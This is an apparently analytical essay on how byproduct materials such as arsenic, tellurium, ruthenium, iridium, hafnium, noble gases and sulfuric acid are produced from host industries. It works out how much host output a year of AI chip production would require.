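Makers of gallium arsenide need arsenic that is 99.9999% pure. One way to reach that purity is to convert the metal to a chloride, distil the chloride and reduce it with hydrogen.

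USGS estimates that the world produced 61,000 tonnes of arsenic trioxide in 2025. That amount contains about 46,000 tonnes of arsenic. Turning all the gallium produced that year into gallium arsenide would have taken only about 970 tonnes of arsenic, or 2% of the total. Arsenic metal cost $1.85 a pound in the United States, and more than 80% of the arsenic used there went into pesticides and wood preservatives.

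Arsenic also has ores of its own. The most abundant is arsenopyrite, which is 46% arsenic by weight. Heating it without air drives off the arsenic as a vapour:

FeAsS → FeS + As

A tonne of arsenic takes about 2.2 tonnes of pure arsenopyrite. Devon Great Consols in England opened as a copper mine in 1844, but arsenic from arsenopyrite became its main product as the copper ran out. In China, miners at Shimen in Hunan dug realgar, an arsenic sulfide, for centuries until the mine closed in 2011.

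A plant near Marrakech still produces arsenic from cobalt-arsenide ore, without copper. Morocco's output in 2025 contained about 3,800 tonnes of arsenic, nearly four times the amount needed to turn all the world's gallium into gallium arsenide. Arsenic can clearly be produced without copper, and its toxicity is a bigger obstacle than its supply.

### Selenium and tellurium from the slime

Anode slime usually contains 1 to 4% tellurium, though Nakhaei and colleagues list values from 0.4% at the Kayseri refinery in Turkey to 3.9% at Saganoseki in Japan. Gold matters more than tellurium to the companies that treat the slime, and Moosavi Khoonsari (2024) stresses gold's importance to copper smelters and miners. Revenue from gold and silver usually covers the cost of the slime plant.

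To recover selenium, many refineries roast the slime in air, which turns the selenium into a gas, selenium dioxide. The plant absorbs the gas in water and adds sulfur dioxide, which precipitates the selenium:

H₂SeO₃ + 2 SO₂ + H₂O → Se + 2 H₂SO₄

Tellurium takes more steps. In one common process, sulfuric acid at about 120°C and pressurised oxygen dissolve the tellurium and copper but leave most of the selenium behind:

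Cu₂Te + 2 H₂SO₄ + 2 O₂ → 2 CuSO₄ + H₂TeO₃ + H₂O

The refiner then adds copper metal, which precipitates copper telluride again, this time with more than ten times the tellurium content of the slime. Many companies stop there and store the copper telluride or sell it cheaply, because separating the two elements is difficult. Refineries in Texas and Utah export theirs. To finish the job, a plant dissolves the tellurium in caustic soda with oxygen, and a current deposits the metal:

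TeO₃²⁻ + 3 H₂O + 4 e⁻ → Te + 6 OH⁻

Solar panel makers and chipmakers need purer tellurium. *Purification principles and methodologies to produce high purity tellurium* (Chung, 2025) attributes a sharp rise in demand for high-purity tellurium to the growth of the solar industry since the early 2000s.

#### How much copper it takes

World refineries produced about 1,000 tonnes of tellurium in 2025, more than 90% of it from anode slime, by the estimates of Flanagan (2026), in *Tellurium*. Selenium output was about 3,800 tonnes, with more than 80% from slime (Flanagan (2026), in *Selenium*). Mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper, according to Flanagan, in *Copper*. The host ratios should leave out the 22% that comes from leaching, because it bypasses the smelter and the anodes:

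23 million × 0.78 ≈ 18 million tonnes of copper

18 million ÷ (1,000 × 0.9) ≈ 20,000 tonnes of copper per tonne of tellurium

18 million ÷ (3,800 × 0.8) ≈ 5,900 tonnes of copper per tonne of selenium

A refinery that recovered more of its tellurium would need less copper than this. Nassar, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global tellurium supply potential from electrolytic copper refining* that the world's anode slime contained 1,930 tonnes of tellurium in 2018, nearly four times reported production that year. By that estimate, refineries that recovered all of it would need about 9,000 tonnes of copper per tonne of tellurium, and producers could almost double their 2025 output without any more copper.

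Copper production could also grow without adding any tellurium if it expanded mainly by solvent leaching. USGS notes that this process does not recover tellurium.

Selenium and tellurium prices have little effect on how much copper refiners produce. At 2025 American prices, a tonne of electrolytically refined copper was worth about $10,800 and came with about $6 of tellurium and $5 of selenium. China began requiring exporters to document the end users of tellurium in February 2025, and its average price rose by 60% in the United States and 84% in Europe. Estimated world tellurium output hardly changed, though refineries had about 300 tonnes of unused capacity.

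#### Tellurium without copper

Sweden produced 48 tonnes of tellurium in concentrate in 2025, worth about $7 million at the European price. The tellurium comes from Kankberg, a mine that the Swedish company Boliden runs mainly for gold. Thermoelectric devices, including laser coolers, use 15% of the world's tellurium, or about 150 tonnes. Kankberg could supply nearly a third of that.

Nakhaei and colleagues describe tests on ore from a gold and silver deposit at Xiaoqinling in China, where flotation recovered 95% of the tellurium, in a concentrate containing 241 grams of it per tonne. Producing a tonne of tellurium would take at least 4,100 tonnes of this concentrate. Each tonne of concentrate also contained 90 grams of gold, worth thousands of dollars, while the tellurium was worth $36. Tellurium would therefore be a byproduct of gold there, but as at Apex, that matters less to an economy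 that ignores prices.

China also has a deposit, Dashuigou in Sichuan, where tellurium is the main metal of value. Flanagan puts Chinese tellurium output in 2025 at 800 tonnes, a figure that does not list any output from Dashuigou separately.

Old copper tailings may contain far more tellurium than any of these deposits, because concentrators have discarded most of the tellurium they handled. Nakhaei and colleagues found no study of how to recover it from the tailings. The tellurium is in specks that would need very fine grinding, and much of the material around them is pyrite.

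Flanagan considers recovering selenium from coal ash technically feasible but uneconomic for the foreseeable future. Lead, nickel and zinc ores are other potential sources. It therefore seems possible in principle to produce selenium without the copper industry, though there is less evidence from working plants than there is for tellurium. Bismuth selenide can replace bismuth telluride in some thermoelectric devices, but selenium, like tellurium, comes from copper slime.

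### Ruthenium and iridium in South African ore

Copper slime also contains small amounts of platinum-group metals, but most ruthenium and iridium come from the Bushveld Complex in South Africa, a huge body of igneous rock with thin layers rich in platinum and palladium. South Africa mined about 120 of the world's 170 tonnes of platinum in 2025, according to *Platinum-Group Metals* (Schulte, 2026).

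Miners mainly work two of these layers, the Merensky Reef and the UG2. Each contains only a few grams of platinum-group metals per tonne. Much of the ruthenium is in laurite, a ruthenium sulfide that also holds some iridium. In the UG2, tiny grains of laurite often lie inside grains of chromite, a chromium ore, so the concentrator has to grind the rock finely and still loses some of the laurite.

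#### Through the smelter and refinery

Flotation produces a concentrate of iron, nickel and copper sulfides that also contains the platinum-group metals. An electric furnace melts the concentrate, and the platinum-group metals collect in the matte rather than the slag. A converter blows air through the matte to remove most of the iron. Sulfuric acid and pressurised oxygen then dissolve the nickel and copper, leaving a residue that may be about half platinum-group metals, roughly 100,000 times their concentration in the ore.

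The refinery dissolves this residue in hydrochloric acid and chlorine. It usually removes gold and palladium first, often with solvents. Ammonium chloride can then precipitate the platinum as a salt, which turns to metal when heated.

Iridium would form a similar salt and contaminate the platinum. To prevent this, the refiner first reduces the iridium to a form that stays dissolved. After the platinum is out, the refiner oxidises the iridium again and precipitates it:

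H₂IrCl₆ + 2 NH₄Cl → (NH₄)₂IrCl₆ + 2 HCl

Hydrogen reduces this salt to metal. Refineries instead separate ruthenium with a strong oxidant, which converts it to ruthenium tetroxide. The tetroxide evaporates from the solution, and hydrochloric acid captures the vapour. Some refineries do this before removing the platinum and others after, but iridium and rhodium generally come out last. The whole sequence can take months, so mining more ore would not quickly bring more iridium to market.

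#### How much comes with each tonne of platinum

The proportions depend on the layer. In typical analyses, platinum makes up about 59% of the precious metals in Merensky ore, ruthenium 8% and iridium 1%. The UG2 has about 41% platinum, 12% ruthenium and 2% iridium. The table's figures for world output are 30 tonnes of ruthenium in 2024, an estimate from *Ultra-rare metal rides AI boom as commodities star performer*, and roughly 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium.

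| Source | Ruthenium per tonne of platinum | Iridium per tonne of platinum |
|---|---|---|
| Merensky ore | 140 kg | 17 kg |
| UG2 ore | 290 kg | 50 kg |
| World output, 2024 | 170 kg | about 40 kg |

Based on the world figures, each tonne of ruthenium comes with about 6 tonnes of platinum, and each tonne of iridium with about 24. These ratios are small compared with copper's, but the ore contains very little of these metals. If UG2 ore contains 5 grams of precious metals per tonne, a tonne of ruthenium takes at least 1.7 million tonnes of ore and a tonne of iridium about 10 million. Producing a kilogram of iridium takes about four times as much ore as producing a kilogram of xenon takes air, and miners have to dig the ore from deep underground.

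A dedicated source of ruthenium and iridium could still be fairly small. One mine that processed 3 million tonnes of UG2 ore a year would handle about 1.8 tonnes of ruthenium and 300 kilograms of iridium, before losses. It would need its own concentrator, smelter and refinery, and it would produce platinum even if there were no demand for it. If chipmakers needed no more ruthenium and iridium than this, the platinum industry could shrink to that one mine and its plants.

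#### Sources without a platinum mine

Russia's platinum-group metals come mostly from nickel and copper mines that also produce a lot of palladium, so relying on them would only replace one host industry with another. Schulte also mentions small quantities from copper-nickel mining in Michigan.

Iridium once had an independent source. In the early twentieth century, prospectors in Tasmania dug osmiridium, a natural alloy of osmium and iridium, out of stream gravels and sold it for fountain pen tips. They produced only around a tonne of alloy over several decades, so deposits like these could not come close to replacing the 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium that platinum miners supply each year.

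Spent nuclear fuel is a more promising alternative source of ruthenium. Fission creates roughly 2 kilograms of it per tonne of fuel, and the world's reactors discharge about 10,000 tonnes of fuel a year. That fuel contains about 20 tonnes of ruthenium, two-thirds of the market supply in 2024. Some of it is radioactive at first, but the longest-lived radioactive isotope present in quantity has a half-life of about a year, so most of the radioactivity would disappear within a few decades. Nobody recovers this ruthenium commercially, and doing so would require plants that dissolve spent fuel behind heavy shielding. Spent fuel is not a useful source of iridium, because fission produces practically none.

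### The ruthenium price spike of 2025 and 2026

Ruthenium cost an average of $451 an ounce in 2024. Demand from hard-disk makers then rose as companies built data centres to store more data for AI. Hard disks contain a ruthenium film less than a nanometre thick. Chinese chemical companies also wanted ruthenium for catalysts used to make nylon, according to Johnson Matthey (2025), a British company that refines platinum-group metals.

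By mid-2025 the price of ruthenium had matched its 2021 peak and was close to the 2007 record of $870, according to IPMI's *Commodity Roundup*. On 13 March 2026 it was about $1,750, up from $560 a year earlier and twice the 2007 record (Mukherjee, in *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply*).

The mines did not produce more ore in response. Schulte estimates that South Africa's output of platinum-group metals fell by 9% in 2025, and attributes the fall to declining palladium prices, the expense of deep mining and unreliable electricity. The research firm Metals Focus estimates that demand for ruthenium exceeded new supply by 312,000 ounces (9.7 tonnes) that year (Creamer Media's *Middle East conflict, regionalisation of markets contribute to shift in PGM sourcing* (2026)). This deficit was nearly a third of the 2024 supply, and buyers could cover it only from existing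 stocks. Metals Focus predicts a further deficit in 2026, of 203,000 ounces.

Customers are making part of the adjustment instead. Johnson Matthey (2026) expects ruthenium demand to fall by 6% in 2026, because lower use in chemicals will outweigh a five-year high in use in hard disks. Price may not explain all of that fall, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also forced some Asian chemical plants to cut production. Investors probably also pushed the price up, so the increase overstates the physical shortage.

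Ruthenium matters more to a mine's revenue than gallium does to an alumina refinery's. If all 30 tonnes of ruthenium mined in 2024 came from South Africa, its mines produced about 0.24 ounces for each ounce of platinum. Those 0.24 ounces were worth $107 at the 2024 price, or 11% of the value of the platinum. At $1,750 an ounce, they would be worth about $420, or 19% of the $2,190 average platinum price that Metals Focus forecasts in Kitco News' *Platinum shines brightest in bullish 2026 PGM outlook*. Ruthenium's share of total revenue is smaller because the mines also earn a lot from palladium and rhodium.

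Platinum reached a record price in January 2026, yet Johnson Matthey still expected South African and Russian mines to ship less of it that year. The episode is therefore not a clean test of whether a byproduct's price can increase production of its host metal, because platinum's own price did not do so in the same period. The South African producer Northam Platinum blames two decades of limited investment in new mines, which higher prices cannot quickly make up for because new shafts take years to sink.

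The average price of iridium fell by 9% in 2025, to $4,400 an ounce, as investors lost enthusiasm for the hydrogen equipment that uses it. Ruthenium, which comes from the same mines, meanwhile became more expensive. A mine could not respond by producing less iridium and more ruthenium, because its ore determines the ratio between them.

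## Hafnium from nuclear-grade zirconium

Advanced processors contain a film of hafnium oxide, but hafnium has no ore of its own. It comes mixed with zirconium, which is plentiful, and most users of zirconium don't separate the two metals. Companies separate them mainly because nuclear reactors need zirconium without hafnium. The price of hafnium has risen so much since 2021 that some companies now plan to separate the metals largely to get the hafnium.

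### Why the two metals stay together

Hafnium is directly below zirconium in the periodic table, and the lower element in a column usually has larger atoms. But hafnium follows the rare-earth elements, and its extra nuclear charge pulls its electrons inward, which cancels almost all of the expected increase in size. The ionic radii are 0.085 nanometres for hafnium and 0.086 for zirconium (齊藤, 2019, *ハフニウム(Hafnium)*). The two ions also carry the same charge, so hafnium can replace zirconium in crystals of zircon (ZrSiO₄), the main zirconium ore. Mendeleev predicted the element in 1869, but nobody identified it until 1923.

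Hafnium occurs with zirconium at about one part to 50 by weight, according to CafeF's *Nga thuộc 'Tứ cường thế giới' tinh chế được kim loại* (2026). Most zircon goes into ceramics, foundry moulds and heat-resistant bricks, where the hafnium does no harm. Argus (2026) quotes prices for Chinese zirconium sponge, the porous metal that comes out of the reduction furnace, by its combined zirconium and hafnium content.

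Reactors need much purer zirconium. Their uranium fuel sits in thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding, because zirconium absorbs very few neutrons. Hafnium absorbs about 600 times as many, which makes it useful in control rods but harmful in cladding. A hafnium atom weighs nearly twice as much as a zirconium atom, so natural zirconium contains about one hafnium atom for every 98 of zirconium:

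600 ÷ 98 ≈ 6

The hafnium would therefore absorb about six times as many neutrons as the zirconium around it. Nuclear standards typically limit hafnium to 100 parts per million, which adds only about 3% to the zirconium's absorption.

### From sand to two metals

Miners get most zircon from heavy-mineral sands, usually along with titanium minerals. In the chloride route, a plant heats the zircon with coke and chlorine to about 1,000°C:

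ZrSiO₄ + 4 C + 4 Cl₂ → ZrCl₄ + SiCl₄ + 4 CO

As the gas cools, zirconium tetrachloride turns solid at about 330°C, while silicon tetrachloride stays a gas down to 58°C. Hafnium goes through the same reaction and condenses with the zirconium, so this step removes the silicon but leaves the two metals mixed.

#### Solvent extraction

American plants have traditionally dissolved the mixed chlorides in water, added a thiocyanate salt, and brought the solution into contact with methyl isobutyl ketone, an oily solvent that takes up hafnium more readily than zirconium. One contact separates the metals only partly, so the plants repeat it many times, with the two liquids flowing in opposite directions. Sulfuric acid then strips the hafnium from the solvent.

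The plant precipitates each metal and heats it to make an oxide. To make metal, it has to react the oxide with carbon and chlorine, which chlorinates the zirconium a second time.

Chinese companies often start without chlorine gas. An October 2026 filing by the Chinese producer Orient Zirconic describes a process that uses zircon, caustic soda and hydrochloric acid to make zirconium oxychloride, a water-soluble salt. A separation plant can dissolve the salt and feed the solution directly into solvent extraction.

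#### Extractive distillation

The French nuclear company Framatome avoids the second chlorination by separating the chlorides as vapours. It feeds them into a column at about 350°C, where a molten salt of potassium and aluminium chlorides flows downwards. Zirconium tetrachloride dissolves more readily in the salt, so it collects at the bottom, while the vapour at the top becomes richer in hafnium tetrachloride. The method uses no thiocyanate and produces less liquid waste, but the column has to withstand hot, corrosive chlorides and keep out moisture.

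An economy without the solvents or the column could use an older method. Soviet plants separated hafnium from zirconium by dissolving potassium fluoride salts of the two metals and recrystallising them repeatedly, which works because the salts differ slightly in solubility.

#### Reduction

Magnesium turns either chloride into metal by the Kroll process, which titanium producers also use:

HfCl₄ + 2 Mg → Hf + 2 MgCl₂

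The plant distils off the leftover magnesium and magnesium chloride under vacuum. To make purer hafnium, it heats the metal with iodine to form a vapour, which breaks down on a hot wire and deposits hafnium as a rod called crystal bar.

### The compounds that chip factories buy

A chip factory needs a hafnium compound, so it can skip the reduction. One suitable compound is hafnium tetrachloride itself, after further purification. The factory lets its vapour into a chamber, where a single layer sticks to the wafer, and then pumps out the excess and lets in water vapour:

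HfCl₄ + 2 H₂O → HfO₂ + 4 HCl

Each cycle adds at most about a tenth of a nanometre, so a gate insulator takes a few dozen cycles. Many factories prefer liquid compounds in which hafnium is bonded to nitrogen, because a liquid is easier to deliver evenly than a heated solid. Chemical companies make these liquids from hafnium tetrachloride too.

Chipmakers and jet engine makers therefore compete for the same intermediate. As prices rose in 2022, a trading firm told Argus that Chinese producers were keeping more of their hafnium as tetrachloride for electronics instead of turning it into crystal bar for aerospace. Figures for hafnium metal can leave out this tetrachloride, so they may understate how much hafnium the separation plants produce.

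Using zirconium oxide in place of hafnium oxide might avoid the need to separate hafnium from zirconium. It is a similar insulator, and memory makers already use it in capacitors. It is less stable than hafnium oxide in contact with hot silicon, which is one reason processor makers chose hafnium. An economy with no separation plant could try to redesign its transistors around zirconium oxide, but it would have to show that they worked and lasted.

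### The few plants that separate them

World supply of pure hafnium metal is 70 to 75 tonnes a year, from France, the United States, China and Russia, according to Argus' *Hafnium supply must expand to meet demand* (2025). The French plant made about 30 tonnes a year and was expected to reach 45 in 2026. Johnston lists one American producer in Oregon and one in Utah but gives no output for either. Argus quotes the founder of a specialty metals company as saying that the two American producers could together add about 50 tonnes a year under their existing permits.

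Russia's only producer is the Chepetsk Mechanical Plant, part of the state nuclear company Rosatom. It used to send up to 95% of its hafnium exports to Europe but has now signed more than ten contracts with buyers in South and East Asia. China exported 7.8 tonnes to the United States in 2024. Argus' *Hafnium approaches two-year high on fresh demand* (2025) puts that at 30% of China's hafnium exports, which implies a total of about 26 tonnes.

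These figures are hard to reconcile. Critical Metals' *CRML Set to Become the Market Leader for Hafnium Production* (2026) puts China's share of world production at about 75%, but if France makes 30 of the world's 75 tonnes, China's share can be at most 60%. Johnston estimates that the United States imported 72 tonnes of unwrought hafnium in 2025, which is close to the estimate for total world production. More than half of American imports in the preceding years came from Germany, which is not one of the four producing countries. The trade figures probably include scrap or count some metal more than once, and the production estimate may also be too low.

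Ore supply does not limit hafnium production. At a hafnium-to-zirconium ratio of 1 to 50, a tonne of zircon concentrate contains about 9.5 kilograms of hafnium. Mines produced about 1.2 million tonnes of concentrate in 2025, containing roughly 11,000 tonnes of hafnium, or about 150 times the supply of pure metal. More than 99% of that hafnium stayed in tiles, bricks, moulds and other zirconium products, or in their waste.

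The nuclear industry therefore supports hafnium production mainly by paying for purified zirconium, which has to be separated from hafnium. Alumina refineries, by contrast, supply the concentrated liquor that makes gallium recovery practical. If reactors closed, the zircon and the separation chemistry would still be available, but someone else would have to pay for the plant.

### Hafnium prices since 2021

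Hafnium cost an average of $781 a kilogram in 2021. By May 2023 it had reached $6,000 to $6,400, the highest price since Argus began assessing it in 2015 (Argus, *Hafnium demand resurfaces, as do supply concerns*, 2023). Aircraft production was recovering from the pandemic just as chipmakers wanted more hafnium. *Aerospace, electronic demand drive hafnium's 400% record surge* (Dareen, 2023) reported that the loss of Russian metal, only a couple of tonnes a year, had worsened the shortage.

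The price then eased before jumping 38% in about two weeks, to $5,100 to $5,800 in early October 2025. Buyers wanted hafnium for chips, memory and gas turbines to power AI data centres. French production problems reduced supply, and one trader had been unable to get a Chinese export licence since October 2024. SMM's *From Stability to Surge* (2026) adds that chipmakers and traders stockpiled the metal. SMM dates China's export controls to the second half of 2025, but the trader's experience supports Argus's date of 2024.

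Hafnium cost $13,500 to $14,000 a kilogram in Rotterdam on 12 May 2026. It was $12,508 on 12 August, according to *铪价延续涨势三祥新材AI半导体受益显著* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Another article on the site, *三祥新材锆铪项目临近投产 AI驱动铪价暴涨88%* (2026), gave an overseas price of 64 million yuan a tonne, or about $9,500 a kilogram, on 31 October. If the quotes are comparable, the price had fallen by about a quarter since August but was still about 12 times its 2021 average.

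The table compares a kilogram of hafnium with the zirconium that comes with it and the zircon needed to supply both. It uses Johnston's annual prices and ignores losses.

| Year | 1 kg of hafnium | 50 kg of zirconium sponge | 106 kg of zircon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $781 | $1,250 | $150 |
| 2022 | $1,590 | $1,500 | $230 |
| 2023 | $6,130 | $1,400 | $210 |
| 2024 | $4,560 | $1,200 | $220 |
| 2025 | $3,800 | $1,100 | $200 |

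The hafnium has been worth more than the zirconium since 2022, at least at these prices. Nuclear-grade zirconium costs more than ordinary sponge, but in 2025 it would have had to sell for $76 a kilogram to bring in as much revenue as the hafnium. By Nassar and colleagues' revenue test, hafnium could already be the main product of a plant that sold all its hafnium at the overseas price.

Prices inside China are much lower. 中财网 reported in late November that hafnium oxide cost 6.3 million yuan a tonne, or roughly $1,100 for each kilogram of hafnium in it. That is about the price of 50 kilograms of zirconium sponge. The cost of turning oxide into metal accounts for some of the gap between Chinese and overseas prices, and export controls probably account for much of the rest.

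### What a plant run for hafnium alone would need

A plant that supplied 75 tonnes of hafnium a year would need about 8,000 tonnes of zircon, or 0.7% of world output. That is about 106 tonnes of zircon per tonne of hafnium, compared with 28,600 tonnes of average bauxite per tonne of gallium. If the plant lost a third of its hafnium, it would need 12,000 tonnes of zircon, or about 1% of world output.

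Extracting the hafnium would leave about 3,750 tonnes of zirconium, or 5,100 tonnes as oxide. Makers of ceramics and heat-resistant bricks could use the oxide, or the plant could store it, since it is stable and not very toxic. Each kilogram of hafnium leaves 68 kilograms of zirconium oxide, a tiny fraction of what a gallium-only refinery would have to throw away per kilogram of gallium.

The plant would be simpler in some ways than one that makes nuclear-grade zirconium, because it could skip reducing the zirconium to metal and would not have to remove the last traces of hafnium from it. If zircon were cheap enough, the plant could also use fewer extraction stages and leave more hafnium in the zirconium.

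An economy without people would still have to process all the zirconium to get the hafnium. By the chlorination equation, 8,000 tonnes of zircon a year would take about 12,000 tonnes of chlorine. Making that chlorine by electrolysis would need a constant 3 or 4 megawatts. Heating and solvent recovery would add to this, but even ten times as much power would be only about 1% of what an alumina industry run only for gallium would use. The plant would also need acids and fresh solvent, and would have to store residues containing some of the zircon's natural uranium and thorium.

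Argus lists permits, physical space, waste, skilled workers and specialty materials, rather than ore, as reasons companies have been slow to build more separation capacity. The market is also so small that one large plant could push down the price that justified building it. A self-sufficient AI would still have to handle the waste and make the specialty materials. If it ran nuclear reactors, it would have a second reason to separate hafnium from zirconium.

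### Plants proposed for hafnium

No plant appears to produce hafnium alone, but several projects would separate it without relying entirely on reactor customers. Daiichi Kigenso, a Japanese maker of zirconium chemicals, already refines zircon in Vietnam and finishes its products in Japan. Mynavi News' *第一稀元素化学工業、半導体向けハフニウムの国内製造技術を確立 2028年の量産化へ* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a solvent extraction process that removes hafnium from its existing intermediate. It planned to send samples to chipmakers and other customers by the end of 2026 and begin mass production in 2028. The process would also make its ordinary zirconium products purer, so they could help pay for the separation.

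A larger project in China is closer to production. Asian Metal's *Liaoning Huaxiang to launch zirconium-hafnium separation project* (2025) describes a new extraction building at a zirconium oxychloride plant owned by a subsidiary of Sanxiang Advanced Materials. The parent's filing, 三祥新材 (2025), puts the cost at up to 300 million yuan (about $42 million) and the construction time at 15 months. The line would make more than 250 tonnes of hafnium oxychloride a year, plus 8,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade zirconium oxychloride and 11,740 tonnes of an ultra-high-purity grade.

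If these are the usual hydrated salts, they contain about 109 tonnes of hafnium and 5,600 tonnes of zirconium, almost exactly the natural ratio. One building could separate more hafnium than Argus' estimate of the world's supply of the pure metal. Only about two-fifths of the zirconium salt is nuclear grade, but the nuclear business still matters to Sanxiang, which sells zirconium sponge to Framatome. The line was being commissioned in late November 2026, and brokers expected it to start production by the end of the year.

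Critical Metals, an American-listed mining company, proposes to get hafnium from eudialyte, a different zirconium mineral, at its Tanbreez deposit in Greenland. It expects to produce 130,000 tonnes of concentrate a year by 2030, with at least 2,300 parts per million of hafnium, and plans to refine half of it in Romania. That half would contain about 150 tonnes of hafnium. The company's forecast of 120 to 150 tonnes a year therefore assumes that the refinery recovers at least 80% of the hafnium, which is optimistic for an unbuilt plant. The same ore would also supply rare earths, so hafnium from this project would be a byproduct of rare-earth mining too.

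The proposal closest to a hafnium-only plant is in Shanghang, in China's Fujian province. The Shanghang Key Project Development and Service Center is seeking 1.6 billion yuan for a plant that would make 200 tonnes of hafnium oxide and 2,000 tonnes of zirconium oxide a year. At the natural ratio, that much hafnium would come with about 11,500 tonnes of zirconium oxide, nearly six times the amount the plant plans to make. The plant would have to sell the rest of the zirconium in another form, discard it, or buy material from which another company had already removed most of the zirconium. The project has a feasibility study but still needs an investor.

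## How much host output a year of chips needs

On generous assumptions, a year's AI processors need less than 3% of the output of almost every host industry. The exception is zinc, which yields indium as a byproduct. Some processors have a thin indium pad that carries heat away from the chip, and if all AI processors had one, the pads could take the indium from about 7% of the world's zinc production. All chips made today need more, perhaps a sixth of the alumina industry's output for gallium and a third of zinc smelting for germanium. Both figures are upper limits because they count all gallium and germanium as chip material.

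### The mass balance

The host feed that a year of chips requires is:

H = (N × q) ÷ (g × r)

H is the amount of host feed that plants process in a year, such as tonnes of bauxite. N is the number of wafers, and q is the amount of byproduct chipmakers buy per wafer. The grade, g, is the byproduct's share of the host feed, and r is the fraction of the byproduct that the plant recovers. The host ratio is 1 ÷ (g × r).

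Chipmakers buy more of a material than they leave on the wafer. Some of the vapour that deposits a film coats the chamber or leaves in the exhaust. The factory then etches away most of the film to form the pattern, and it also deposits film on test wafers and on chips that turn out faulty. Neon, helium and sulfuric acid leave nothing on the wafer, so for them q is the amount the factory uses up.

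### Counting the wafers

Wafers come in several sizes, so total chip production has to be measured by area. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, put silicon wafer shipments in 2025 at 12,973 million square inches. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 109.6 square inches, so the total equals 118 million wafers of that size.

AI processors use a tiny part of this silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* gives a projection of 688,000 wafers for the whole AI market.

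Neither count includes the memory stacked beside each processor, which probably takes more silicon than the processor. Epoch AI puts the 2025 market for this memory at about $31.6 billion, over 90% of it for the same four designers. If the memory cost $14 a gigabyte and each wafer yielded 1,000 gigabytes, those designers used about 2 million memory wafers. They also used more than 500,000 wafers' worth of the packaging that joins memory to processor. The AI case therefore ranges from 400,000 wafers for the processors alone to about 3 million with memory and packaging.

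These figures are rising quickly. TSMC made about 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025 with its 3-nanometre process, one of the two that the leading AI processors use, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that AI accounts for just under 60% of that process in 2026 and may reach 86% in 2027. Even at TSMC's late 2025 rate of output, AI would take nearly a million of these wafers in 2026. Total silicon shipments are growing more slowly, and were 7.4% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026).

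### Hafnium from film to zircon

The hafnium oxide film in a processor is only a few nanometres thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Many Paths To Hafnium Oxide*. For a film 2 nanometres thick over a whole 300 mm wafer:

707 cm² × 0.0000002 cm ≈ 0.00014 cm³ of hafnium oxide

0.00014 cm³ × 9.7 g/cm³ ≈ 1.4 mg of hafnium oxide

1.4 mg × 0.85 ≈ 1.2 mg of hafnium

Factories deposit the film one atomic layer at a time. *New development of atomic layer deposition*, a review of the technique, estimates that about 60% of the precursor, the vapour that supplies the metal, is wasted. In experiments cited in the review, 50.4% of an aluminium precursor ended up on the wafers. Hafnium precursors may behave differently, but if 40% of the hafnium stays on the wafer, the factory has to buy 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 mg of hafnium per wafer.

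At that rate, 400,000 AI wafers would take 1.2 kilograms of hafnium a year. Zircon contains about 0.95% hafnium, so a plant that lost a third of the hafnium would need 190 kilograms of zircon. Even if all 118 million wafers had the film, they would take about 350 kilograms of hafnium and 56 tonnes of zircon.

Estimates of how much hafnium chipmakers buy are far higher. In Argus Media's *Semiconductors alter minor metal demand/supply balances* (2025), Andrew Matheson, who runs a specialty metals company, puts semiconductor demand at 40 tonnes in 2024. Averaged over 118 million wafers, that is about 340 mg each, more than 100 times the calculated figure.

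The gap is partly because Matheson's estimate covers filaments, electrodes and the capacitors in memory chips as well as gates. Memory capacitors are tall, narrow tubes, so the walls of all the capacitors on a wafer can have dozens of times the wafer's area. A film 5 nanometres thick over 50 times the area would hold 125 times as much hafnium as the gate film. But many memory chips use mostly zirconium oxide in their capacitors, so capacitors probably explain only part of the 40 tonnes. The fins and stacked sheets of modern transistors also have more surface than a flat wafer, and suppliers lose some hafnium when they make and purify the precursor.

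Matheson puts world hafnium production in 2024 at about 138 tonnes, out of a capacity of 245 tonnes. His production estimate is nearly double the 70 to 75 tonnes that Argus gives for pure metal, but it may include hafnium sold as compounds. He expects semiconductor demand for hafnium to reach 64 tonnes a year by 2030.

The hundredfold gap makes little difference to the zirconium industry. If chips used 40 tonnes of hafnium, extracting it would take about 6,300 tonnes of zircon, or 0.5% of world output.

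### Gases and acid per wafer

For materials that don't remain in the finished chip, dividing the world's chipmaking use by the number of wafers gives a rough average per wafer. Some wafers need much more than others. A wafer of simple power chips might go through the lithography machines 15 times, and a wafer of advanced processors several times as often. The AI estimates below therefore range from 400,000 wafers at the average rate to 3 million at five times that rate, or 0.3% to 13% of what all chips use.

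#### Neon, krypton and xenon

Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, and laser makers have since cut consumption. USGS puts world neon production in 2025 at 800 million litres, or about 720 tonnes. If chipmakers used 32% of that, the same share as in the United States, they used about 230 tonnes. The 540-tonne and 230-tonne estimates give an average of 2 to 5 litres per wafer.

Neon use per laser gives a similar estimate. A laser that used 190 cubic metres of neon a year and printed 1.5 million wafer layers would use about 0.13 litres per layer. A wafer with 30 such layers would then take about 4 litres, which is within the range calculated from world totals.

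Krypton requires more air than neon. World krypton production was about 110 million litres in 2025, and 67% of American krypton goes to semiconductors. If the same share held worldwide, chips used about 74,000 cubic metres, which would take at least 67 billion cubic metres of air. Neon needs at most 35 billion, and the same calculation for xenon gives about 50 billion. A plant can take all three gases from the same air, so the air processed for krypton would also supply the neon and xenon. Compressing that much air would take 400 to 600 megawatts, about twice the earlier estimate for neon alone.

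#### Helium

Chipmaking uses roughly 32 million cubic metres of helium a year, which comes to 270 litres per wafer. If factories recovered 80% of it, they would have to buy only 54 litres per wafer.

#### Sulfuric acid

Chip factories use between 0.7 and 7.4 million tonnes of sulfuric acid a year, or 6 to 62 kilograms per wafer. The upper figure looks too high because it amounts to about 34 litres of acid for a 128-gram wafer.

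### Gallium, indium and germanium around the processor

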